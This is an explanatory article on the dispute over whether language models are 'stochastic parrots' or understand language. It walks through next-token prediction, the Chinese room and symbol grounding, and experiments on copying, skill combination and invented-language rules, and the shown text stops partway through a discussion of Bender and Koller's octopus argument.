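# Stochastic parrots or understanding: how evidence changed the dispute over language models

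## Language models and the older arguments about machine understanding

A "stochastic parrot" is a computer program that produces fluent text without understanding it. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the phrase in a 2021 paper about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone who uses it may mean that a language model only recombines text that people wrote, or that it has no access to meaning, no model of the world, no ability to reason, or nothing it is trying to tell the reader. Some of these claims could be true and others false, since a program might work out a chess problem correctly and still intend nothing by its sentences. Since 2020 researchers have tested some of the claims and argued about the others. Following their work requires a rough idea of how a language model works and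 some knowledge of the dispute about machine understanding, which is decades older than the technology.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Given some text, it returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

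Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" and, for simplicity, only four candidates for the next word. The last column here shows how a program turns such a table into text.

| Next word | Probability | Random number that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
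| that | 0.08 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and this random draw is what "stochastic" refers to in "stochastic parrot". If the number is 0.31, it falls in the first band, so the program prints "all", adds it to the prompt and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". The new table gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02, and the program draws again. The chance of getting "all the" from the original prompt is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

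Training uses the same kind of table. Engineers take a passage that somebody wrote, have the network predict each token from the ones before it, and score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the next token is "all", the score is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is "that", the score is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A probability of 1 for the right token would score 0. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the score. Pretraining repeats this process over an enormous amount of text. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens.

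The worked example fits the parrot view, since "So long, and thanks for all the fish" is the title of a novel and a network can complete it from memory. Jurafsky and Martin also give examples that call for other knowledge. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" takes knowing that dahlias are flowers. A network that fills such gaps well across millions of passages must have some internal means of doing so, but this could be a stored phrase or a general procedure, and the score alone doesn't show which. The network also learns writers' habits. After training on enough sentences in which "he" follows "The professor said that", it gives "he" a high probability.

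The distributional hypothesis is one explanation of why text alone carries this much information. According to this hypothesis, which linguists developed in the 1950s, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who doesn't know the word "difficult" but reads of difficult decisions and of hills that are difficult to climb can notice that "hard" appears in the same places and guess that the two words have similar meanings. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to tokens that appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin limit the hypothesis to "some aspects of meaning", and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much of meaning those aspects make up.

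### From predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues text, and the continuation is not always an answer. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next tokens are "Charles" and then "Darwin", because answers usually follow questions in the training text. But sometimes a question is followed by another quiz question, and a pretrained model may well produce that instead. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes the model's incentive as using any hint in the prompt that reduces uncertainty about the next token. It notes that developers add further training because this incentive does not guarantee the output the user wants.

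That further training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and developers adjust its parameters to make highly rated kinds of output more probable.

Reasoning models, which reached the public in 2024, go through another round of training. The model works through problems whose results a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and writes out long intermediate steps before its answer. Training then makes the sequences that ended in a correct answer more likely, without comparing them with text a person wrote. The network still produces probabilities for one token at a time, but they no longer estimate how some document continues.

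### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves open

The common dismissal that language models only predict the next token describes the output format of every language model and the training objective of a pretrained one, but not what the parameters come to encode. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, treat next-token prediction as a way to acquire a language, and hold that we cannot infer from it how the system then uses that language. They also point out that the prediction score falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, while performance on reasoning tests is much harder to infer from that score.

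Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask the reader to imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first is good at answering questions about 1970s pitchers and useless at explaining how to whisk an egg. They also argue from function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to optimise it for play. By the same logic, a network that developers have optimised for giving advice is more than a token predictor. The argument seems right about what such a system is *for*, but it settles little about meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues note that being a next-token predictor and being a stochastic parrot are different properties, and that neither obviously entails the other.

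*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a model trained to predict one token at a time will also match its training text over longer passages, provided it actually minimises the training objective. Suppose a test could distinguish the model's output from the training text by examining a stretch of *k* tokens, perhaps because the model's paragraphs drift off their subject. That test would contain information the model isn't using, which could improve its next-token predictions. A model that can't be improved in this way therefore produces stretches of text that such tests can't distinguish from the training text. The theorem concerns only the model's output and leaves open what happens inside the model.

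### Probes and interventions

Even a simple program's output can mislead. In *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, Mueller (2026) shows students a program that seems to understand film reviews, labelling "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. He then reveals the code, which is a list matching words to labels, such as "great" to positive and "hate" to negative. The program would also label "not great" as positive, but a tester who never tried that phrase would not find out. This is a reason for interpretability research, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

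One of the basic tools for studying a network's internal workings is the probe, a classifier trained on the network's internal representations and evaluated for accuracy (Stanford lecture slides, 2025). To test whether a network keeps track of grammatical number, for example, researchers feed it thousands of sentences, record its internal activity (a list of numbers at each token) and train a small classifier to tell from those numbers alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the information is present in the network, though the network may never use it.

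An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe has found. Researchers give the network "The keys to the cabinet", change its internal activity so that the probe now reads "singular", and let it predict the next word. If the probability moves from "are" to "is", the network uses that representation, and if nothing changes, the probe had found a by-product. In the sense that matters for the parrot dispute, a world model is an internal representation that matches some part of the world *and* that the system uses, so a probe alone cannot establish one.

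Probes have shown that a network trained to predict the next token can represent more than that prediction requires, contrary to a common inference. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained small networks on sequences whose first half is random and whose second half repeats the most common token from the first. A running tally of tokens doesn't help predict the random half, yet probes could read the tally from the network's activity there. Rofin and colleagues trace this to two features of the architecture. Later positions can look back at earlier ones, so training on errors late in the sequence also changes what the network computes early on. The network also applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful in one place appears in others. When they blocked both routes, the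 probes did substantially worse. The result shows that the training objective doesn't cap what a network represents, although tallying tokens in a toy task is a long way from understanding a sentence.

### ELIZA and its effect

A program that matched keywords fooled people long before researchers had language models to probe. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program at MIT that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, cut the sentence up around it and put the pieces into a stock frame. One rule turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by keeping the word between "you" and "me". When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark that fits anywhere or went back to something the user had typed earlier. The therapist's role suited the program because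 a therapist who hears about a long boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats" does not seem ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the therapist has a purpose, and Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption.

Shrager (2024) recounts in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on interpretation and misinterpretation in conversation, and did not plan to invent the chatbot. People misinterpreted the program more than he expected. Bender (2026) retells in *Artificial Intelligence* that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her exchanges with it, and that he was surprised when psychologists wanted to use it to widen access to therapy.

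The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together (excerpted in Harkness 2017, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*). He gives the trivial example of a bank customer who thinks the cash machine is grateful because its screen displays "THANK YOU".

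Bender applies the ELIZA effect to current language models. She argues that people reflexively make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, and that language models, though far more complex than ELIZA, also only manipulate linguistic form. The psychological claim is well supported, and it means that a user's strong impression of being understood is poor evidence that the model understands. It is less clear that the claim about language models follows. Discounting users' impressions leaves us without evidence, but that doesn't show that the machine understands nothing. People could check how ELIZA worked by reading its rules, but a language model's rules are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

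### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discussed programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, even though that isn't in the story. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story.

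Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing that he cannot read and a book of rules in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he passes shapes back by following the rules. Unknown to him, the batches are a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has the inputs, the outputs and the program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be sufficient for understanding. He does not deny that a machine could think, since he considers brains to be machines. He attributes their understanding to their causal powers.

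Searle first took up the systems reply, which came from Berkeley. It holds that the man is only one part of a whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do every step in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Someone might insist that he now contains a subsystem that understands Chinese, alongside the English one. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only the rule that one squiggle follows another.

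It is hard to say which side is right. Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rulebook works only if nothing inside a man can understand what the man himself does not, and defenders of the systems reply deny that. Searle's last point also assumes something about what the rulebook contains. Unless it lists every possible conversation, rules good enough to answer any question about the burned hamburger would presumably have to keep track of who ordered what and whether he ate it. This would not persuade Searle, because his argument covers every possible program, including ELIZA, however well it performs and whatever it represents. No test score or probe finding could therefore count against his argument, so a version of the parrot charge that experiments can check has to make a more specific claim.

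### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted Searle's conclusion about pure symbol manipulation and asked what was missing. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols to look up, and never to anything the learner already understands. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a language they know and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and that a program that deals only in symbols is in this position. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, as words in a book do, but the problem is to explain how they could have meaning for the system itself.

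His proposed solution starts with the senses. A person looking at horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which is enough to tell two horses apart. The person then learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and the word "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Once some words are connected to the senses in this way, other words can get their meaning from descriptions that use them. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

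Language models do not fit neatly into Harnad's account. He defined a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules based on their shape, and he held that neural networks do not meet this definition. He proposed them instead as the natural mechanism for learning the filters. A language model trained only on text has that mechanism but can apply it only to the dictionary. The distributional hypothesis gives some reason to think that moving from one definition to another is less meaningless than Harnad supposed, because the world people write about shapes which words occur together. Whether that is enough to count as grounding was still a philosophical question in 1990, but it became an engineering question when networks trained on text began to do well on language tests.

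### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google researchers present BERT, a network that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides of the gap. It sets records on tests of reading comprehension. |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, a next-token predictor with 175 billion parameters that can attempt a new task from a few examples in the prompt. |
| July 2020 | Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller publish the "octopus paper", which argues that a system exposed only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning. |
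| March 2021 | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors publish the "stochastic parrots" paper. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and the dispute reaches the general public. |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. Other developers follow within months. |
| 2026 | AI systems prove famous open problems in mathematics. |

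## What the "stochastic parrots" passage claims, and whether models only recombine text

The phrase "stochastic parrot" sums up one paragraph of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about how big language models should become and the consequences of enlarging them. The models it lists grew from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the environmental damage and expense of this growth fall hardest on the communities least likely to benefit from it. Text from the web also overrepresents dominant views, and nobody can document a collection that large after the fact. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

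The paper contains no new experiments. In lecture slides, Bender (2022) calls it a survey and position paper, says it grew out of a private Twitter conversation with Gebru, and notes that Google approved it internally before submission. Google managers later asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She left the company in December 2020, saying she had been fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team with Gebru and had signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's list of press coverage on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page begins with headlines about Gebru's exit, three months before the paper came out.

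### The claims in the passage

The parrot paragraph is part of an explanation of why people mistake a model's output for meaningful text. One example is a series of questions and answers, mostly written by GPT-3, about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. GPT-3's answer about the group's leader reads like an encyclopedia entry, with dates, military units and a seat in parliament. Bender and her co-authors call such text only *seemingly* coherent, because readers imagine a mind behind it, much as ELIZA's users did.

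They then describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the sequences are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". A few lines earlier, they deny that the model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Together, these statements contain five claims.

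| Claim | What it denies or asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | The model assembles its output from sequences it has observed | Output that the statistics of observed sequences cannot explain |
| No meaning | The assembly takes no account of what the words mean | An argument or experiment showing that a system can learn meaning from text |
| No world model | The model has no internal representation of how things stand in the world | A representation that matches part of the world, and that changes the output when researchers change it |
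| No communicative intent | The model is not trying to bring anything about in a reader | Evidence that it chooses its words to serve some aim regarding the reader |
| No model of the reader | The model has no representation of what the reader knows or believes | A representation of this kind that the model uses |

Someone who refutes one of the five has not refuted the rest, and much of the later argument goes wrong at this point.

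Some of these claims are better supported than others. For the denial of meaning, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* relies on the octopus paper's argument that training text contains only form, and on studies in which models did badly once researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions. For the denials of intent, world model and reader model, it argues only that the text "can't have been" grounded in them, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This argument has some force for intent but is weak for world models, because it infers what a network contains from what went into it. That inference can fail, since Rofin and colleagues' small networks kept a running tally that their immediate task did not require.

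Developers can steer a model toward a style or topic, but in a footnote Bender and her co-authors deny that this amounts to communicative intent. As a test of intent, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This test is more about responsibility than about the network, because a court could hold a company accountable for its chatbot's statements without any change to the model's parameters.

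The passage does not mention reasoning. People who took up the phrase later added "and so cannot reason", and WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports a similar view from Bender, that these systems neither reason nor create. That added claim needs its own argument, because a pocket calculator does long division correctly without intending anything.

### What people came to mean by the phrase

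Bender used the phrase from the start both to describe a mechanism and to warn people about it. In an interview the month before the paper was published, Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), she explains that a language model picks up patterns in its training data and reproduces them when someone uses it. She says the metaphor refers to this haphazard fitting together of patterns and is also "about not being fooled by that", a warning that applies whatever happens inside the network.

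Others read the passage as a prediction about what the technology would never do. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, call this reading the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis and define it as the view that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntax and similar patterns can ultimately explain a model's behaviour. They don't attribute it to the 2021 paper, but say the phrase is often taken to imply it. The hypothesis implies a limit on what models can do, since there should be tasks that no amount of surface statistics can solve.

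The phrase also became a general insult. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joked on Twitter in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In her January 2026 article, Bender interprets this as an attempt to weaken the force of a description that undermined his claim to be building artificial intelligence. She told Gwendolyn Rak, who interviewed her for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026, that other people had taken the phrase as an insult but she had not meant it as one. She said she wanted to give people outside the field a vivid picture of what these systems do.

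Bender has also narrowed the metaphor's scope. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the editors of an education journal, she applies it only to language models used to synthesise text. This excludes language models inside other systems, such as one that helps a transcription program choose between two words that sound alike. She also prefers to derive the metaphor from the verb "to parrot" rather than from the bird, which avoids belittling parrots, since they are clever animals.

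It is harder to say whether Bender herself holds the strong parrot hypothesis. Some of her statements only place the burden of proof on the other side. In a footnote to the January 2026 article, she offers an "alternative hypothesis" to claims that models reason: the system models the distribution of word forms, and the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning. She objects that such claims extrapolate from a finite set of test questions without a theory of how the system produces the right answers. It is fair to ask for such a theory, and interpretability researchers are trying to develop one.

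Other statements do imply a limit on what models can do. The same article discusses the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". A translator into French has to decide whether "they" means the police or the protestors, because the French pronoun is different for each. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer probably changes. Bender grants that surface patterns can approximate the choice, but holds that making it correctly in general requires understanding the text and knowing something about the social world. If so, a system without understanding should fail on enough new sentences of this kind, and one that kept succeeding would be evidence against her description of it.

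She goes further in lectures for general audiences. At Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that shows one of twenty stock answers when shaken. In her slides, on a University of Washington site, she writes that the only thing a model "learns" is which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. Read charitably, "by chance" means that the training objective doesn't select for truth, which is right about pretraining on raw text. The comparison is still misleading, because the toy's answer has nothing to do with the question, while a language model's answer depends on every word of it. The dispute is about how the answer depends on the question.

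### How much text models copy

An older kind of program, the n-gram model, does stitch sequences together. It counts how often each word follows the previous few words in a collection of text, then writes by looking up those counts. If its text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and "he sat on the committee", a model that looks back three words can produce "the cat sat on the committee". That sentence is new, but every four-word stretch of it appears in the text. Bender and her co-authors note that such models usually look back five words or fewer, while newer networks look back much further and can seem coherent over whole paragraphs. The empirical question is whether the newer networks are also stitching sequences together, only with more memory.

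McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure this in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021). They generated text from several models, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and used a set of analyses called RAVEN to check which parts already occurred in the training data. Because people also reuse phrases, the researchers ran the same checks on human-written text that the models had not seen. The models' text was clearly less original than the human text in small pieces, such as short word sequences and the grammatical link between two words, but at least as original in larger structures, such as the overall shape of a sentence. The models also copied some passages outright, including some longer than a thousand words.

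This refutes the idea that models mostly recite, but not the stitching claim, which predicts new large arrangements of familiar small pieces. The n-gram sentence about the cat and the committee would pass a test of sentence-level novelty. McCoy and colleagues got more telling results when they read GPT-2's novel text by hand. New words and sentences were usually well formed, which suggests that the network had learned something about how English builds words. The meaning was less reliable, and GPT-2 fairly often contradicted itself. In 2021 a defender of the parrot view could reasonably have cited that study in support.

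### Combinations that nobody wrote

A better test would ask for text that the training data almost certainly doesn't contain and check whether the result satisfies the request. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, 2023) gives a reason to expect models to pass. It assumes that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or making a statistical inference. Larger models make fewer prediction errors, and because the skills mix at random, the remaining errors can't all fall on unusual combinations. A model that gets better at single skills should therefore also get better at combining them, including in combinations that were absent from its training data.

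Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora, turned this into a test called Skill-Mix later that year. The examiner picks a topic and several random skills from a list of about a hundred, then asks for a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. In one case the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, statistical syllogism and common-sense physics. GPT-4 wrote as a famous duellist who says victory is as certain as an object's fall, reasons that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and would blame any defeat on the ground underfoot.

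Counting shows why such requests are hard to answer from memory. With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are about 79 million ways to choose five skills, and about 7.9 billion ways to combine five skills with one topic. Suppose the training data is as large as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens, which is 200 billion passages of 75 tokens each. Suppose also that any given skill or topic appears in one passage in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that a passage contains five particular skills and one particular topic is then (1/100)^6, or one in a trillion.

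| Skills requested | Possible requests (with 100 topics) | Expected matching passages per request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 million | 2,000 |
| 4 | 408 million | 20 |
| 5 | 7.9 billion | 0.2 |
| 6 | 127 billion | 0.002 |

If each five-skill request had an average of 0.2 matching passages, only about 18% of the requests would have an example in the data. A model that could only reproduce or lightly edit passages it had seen would fail the rest. Yu and colleagues concluded from a calculation of this type, and from GPT-4's reasonable performance with five skills, that the model was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training, and that this went beyond being a stochastic parrot.

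The conclusion is plausible, though the numbers are uncertain. If each skill appeared in one passage in fifty instead of one in a hundred, the average for five skills would rise from 0.2 to 6.4, and nearly every request would have a precedent. Skills also aren't independent in real writing, since a boastful speaker is likely to both use metaphors and blame the ground. Adding skills to the request eventually fixes both problems, but it also lowers the model's performance. The grading is another weakness, because it was done by language models, including GPT-4, with people only spot-checking the results. A fluent paragraph can easily persuade a reader that it contains a statistical syllogism.

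Skill-Mix also doesn't rule out the strong parrot hypothesis. Its requests are unusual, but the sentences that satisfy them are ordinary English, which surface statistics are good at producing. A sharper test would use questions for which surface statistics favor the wrong answer.

### Rules that run against surface statistics

Zimmerman and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2026. They described invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, gave models the descriptions without examples of correct output, and checked whether the models followed the rules. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model that had only been pretrained, and a Qwen model with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps). Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, usually across three wordings of the instructions. To check for contamination, they searched eight large training collections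 for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found one string, in unrelated contexts.

One of the three families of rules, the story family, used pairs of letters that almost never occur together in English. In the first condition, the model just wrote a story of about twenty sentences. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the last two conditions should give similar results.

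In the double-verb family, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first and feel random. Nearby verbs in English are usually related, so a model has to break this pattern to follow the stricter rule. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how similar the two verbs were by comparing their numerical representations.

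The translation tasks had answer keys. In one, the model had to translate between two invented languages under about fifteen constraints. The endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" marked the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second, so copying an ending from one language to the other gives the wrong tense. A harder task, with about seventeen constraints, required an answer made mainly of digits and punctuation, and none of the characters in the correct answer appeared in the prompt.

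| Model | Story: rare letter pairs when the prompt only lists them, and when it asks for the new language | Double verbs: pairs less alike under the stricter rule | Letter translation: closer to the key than random strings | Digit translation: median similarity to the key (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking | 2.1%, 62.9% | Yes | Yes, with the best scores | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2%, 56.6% | Yes | Yes | 0.06 |
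| Qwen, no thinking | 4.2%, 39.6%* | Yes | Yes | No higher than 0.06, but better than random |
| OLMo | 0.6%, 70.7% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Llama (pretraining only) | 0%, 0.04%* | Yes | Yes | 0 |

*Medians from raw output. The other story figures come from output after the researchers had removed surrounding text.

The story results are hard to explain as simple echoing. GPT-4o's prompts contained the same odd letter pairs in both conditions, but it used them almost only when the instructions gave them a purpose. Some echoing was still measurable, since every model used the pairs somewhat more often after mere exposure to them. Llama is the exception to the main result, because its invented-language stories did not differ reliably from those it wrote after mere exposure.

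In the translation task, beating random strings is weak evidence, because the prompt contains the right endings and a model could get part of the way by shuffling them. Exact matches with the answer key are much better evidence, and Qwen produced some in its thinking setting. The digit task is better still, because the prompt contains nothing to copy. On that measure, Qwen with thinking is far ahead, GPT-4o shows barely any sign of following the rules, and OLMo and Llama show none.

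Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong parrot hypothesis is false even for models that have only been pretrained. The evidence is good for models in general. Under the hypothesis, surface statistics explain *everything* a model does, so a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it, and correct translations into a notation that shares no characters with the prompt are clear counterexamples. The evidence is weaker for pretrained-only models. It comes from Llama alone, which failed the most demanding task and gave an ambiguous result on the stories. Llama did best with the double verbs, but Zimmerman and colleagues have not yet checked whether the verb it marked with "-qw" was the irrelevant one. The strongest results come from a model with a good deal of further training, whereas the 2021 passage was about models trained to predict text.

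The researchers acknowledge several limits. They looked only at output, so they cannot tell what representation a successful model used, or whether a failing model lacked the rule or had it but couldn't apply it. They call their result an existence proof of "meaning-mediated abstraction" and deny that it shows human-like understanding or reasoning. Five model settings are too few to reveal what makes one model better than another. The story prompts differed in more than the role of the letter pairs, and a copying error left one condition with two wordings instead of three. The paper covers only part of a larger set of rules, and the rest are to follow.

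Surface statistics strongly influenced the models' performance in the experiment but did not fully explain it. Every model did worse when it had to express familiar relations in unfamiliar symbols. A person would probably find the digit task hard too, but GPT-4o's drop from competence to almost complete failure suggests that its grasp of tense and possession was closely tied to the spellings in which it had learned them. Zimmerman and colleagues write that models are not stochastic parrots, "but they can act like them".

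### When every success is a pattern

Someone who holds the parrot view can accept all of these results and reply that the model has matched a more abstract pattern. The translation task does have a pattern, which is to replace the ending that marks the past in one language with the ending that marks it in the other. Zimmerman and colleagues grant that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, essentially everything in their paper is pattern matching.

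The reply is true, but it leaves the parrot claim without content. "Replace the past-tense ending with the other language's past-tense ending" is a rule of translation, and a person who had learned it would know that bit of grammar. If matching that pattern counts as parroting, no performance could show that a system is *not* a parrot, and Altman's joke becomes literally correct, because people match patterns of this kind whenever they speak. Bender rejects the comparison with people, so she needs to define "stitching" more narrowly, by specifying which patterns the model is limited to. If those patterns are sequences of words and their frequencies, the claim is informative, but the experiments count against it.

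No sharp line separates the two kinds of pattern, as Zimmerman and colleagues also acknowledge. Word frequencies blend gradually into grammar, and grammar into relations between meanings. One can therefore still defend a moderate parrot view, that models rely on shallower patterns more than their fluency suggests. This seems correct for the models in the experiment, the newest of which date from 2025, but it is a claim about degree, and better training could make it less true.

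Bender can also agree that a model manipulates relations between forms in highly abstract ways and still deny that it has access to what any of the forms are about. No translation score can refute that reply. Zimmerman and colleagues use "meaning" for whatever in the instructions explains the output, but the 2021 paper treats a language as a system of signs that pair form with meaning, and the training data supplies only the form. On this view, a model could follow every rule for the past tense in an invented language without knowing that the past tense refers to earlier events.

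## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Before the parrot paper, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a language model trained only on form has "a priori no way" to learn meaning. This is a claim of principle, so if it is right, neither a larger model nor more text would help. The argument depends on how they define "form" and "meaning".

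### Definitions and premises

Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* links an expression *e* to an intent *i* that people can use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*.

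One sentence can serve many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window or a complaint about the landlord. Bender and Koller therefore add a second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays the same in every use. A listener works out the standing meaning first, then combines it with knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. Bender and Koller require standing meanings to have an interpretation, such as a way of checking a sentence against a model of the world, which can be abstract, like a bank account. They don't choose between theories of what standing meanings are.

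The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning, in either sense, relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a system to learn the relation.
4. So a model trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Bender and Koller also use it to predict that a system trained only on form will give some wrong answers and so "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Searle made no such prediction. He supposed that the man in the Chinese room answered perfectly, and argued that the man still did not understand Chinese.

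### The octopus and the Java code

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that cannot see the islands, taps the cable. O knows no English at first but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

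O manages small talk, because its purpose is mostly social and any coherent reply will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but may have noticed that these words occur in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply. A may well accept it, but Bender and Koller say that A alone then gives it meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller hold that O fails here, since a useful answer requires mapping words onto things in the world, along with reasoning and creative thinking.

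A second example removes the social side of language. Suppose engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never show it what any program outputs. They then ask it to run a program. The meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs, and according to Bender and Koller, the code alone contains no information about how to execute it. In their parallel case for English, a model learns from text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are ridiculous, and say the tests are impossible because the training data lack the information needed to pass them.

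### How the predictions fared

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2. It answered a plain plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist is about to advise a man called Robinson. In one continuation the survivalist tells him to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another he says "#YouCanDoIt". Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with "bear" and "stick" but not what those words mean. When they had it complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

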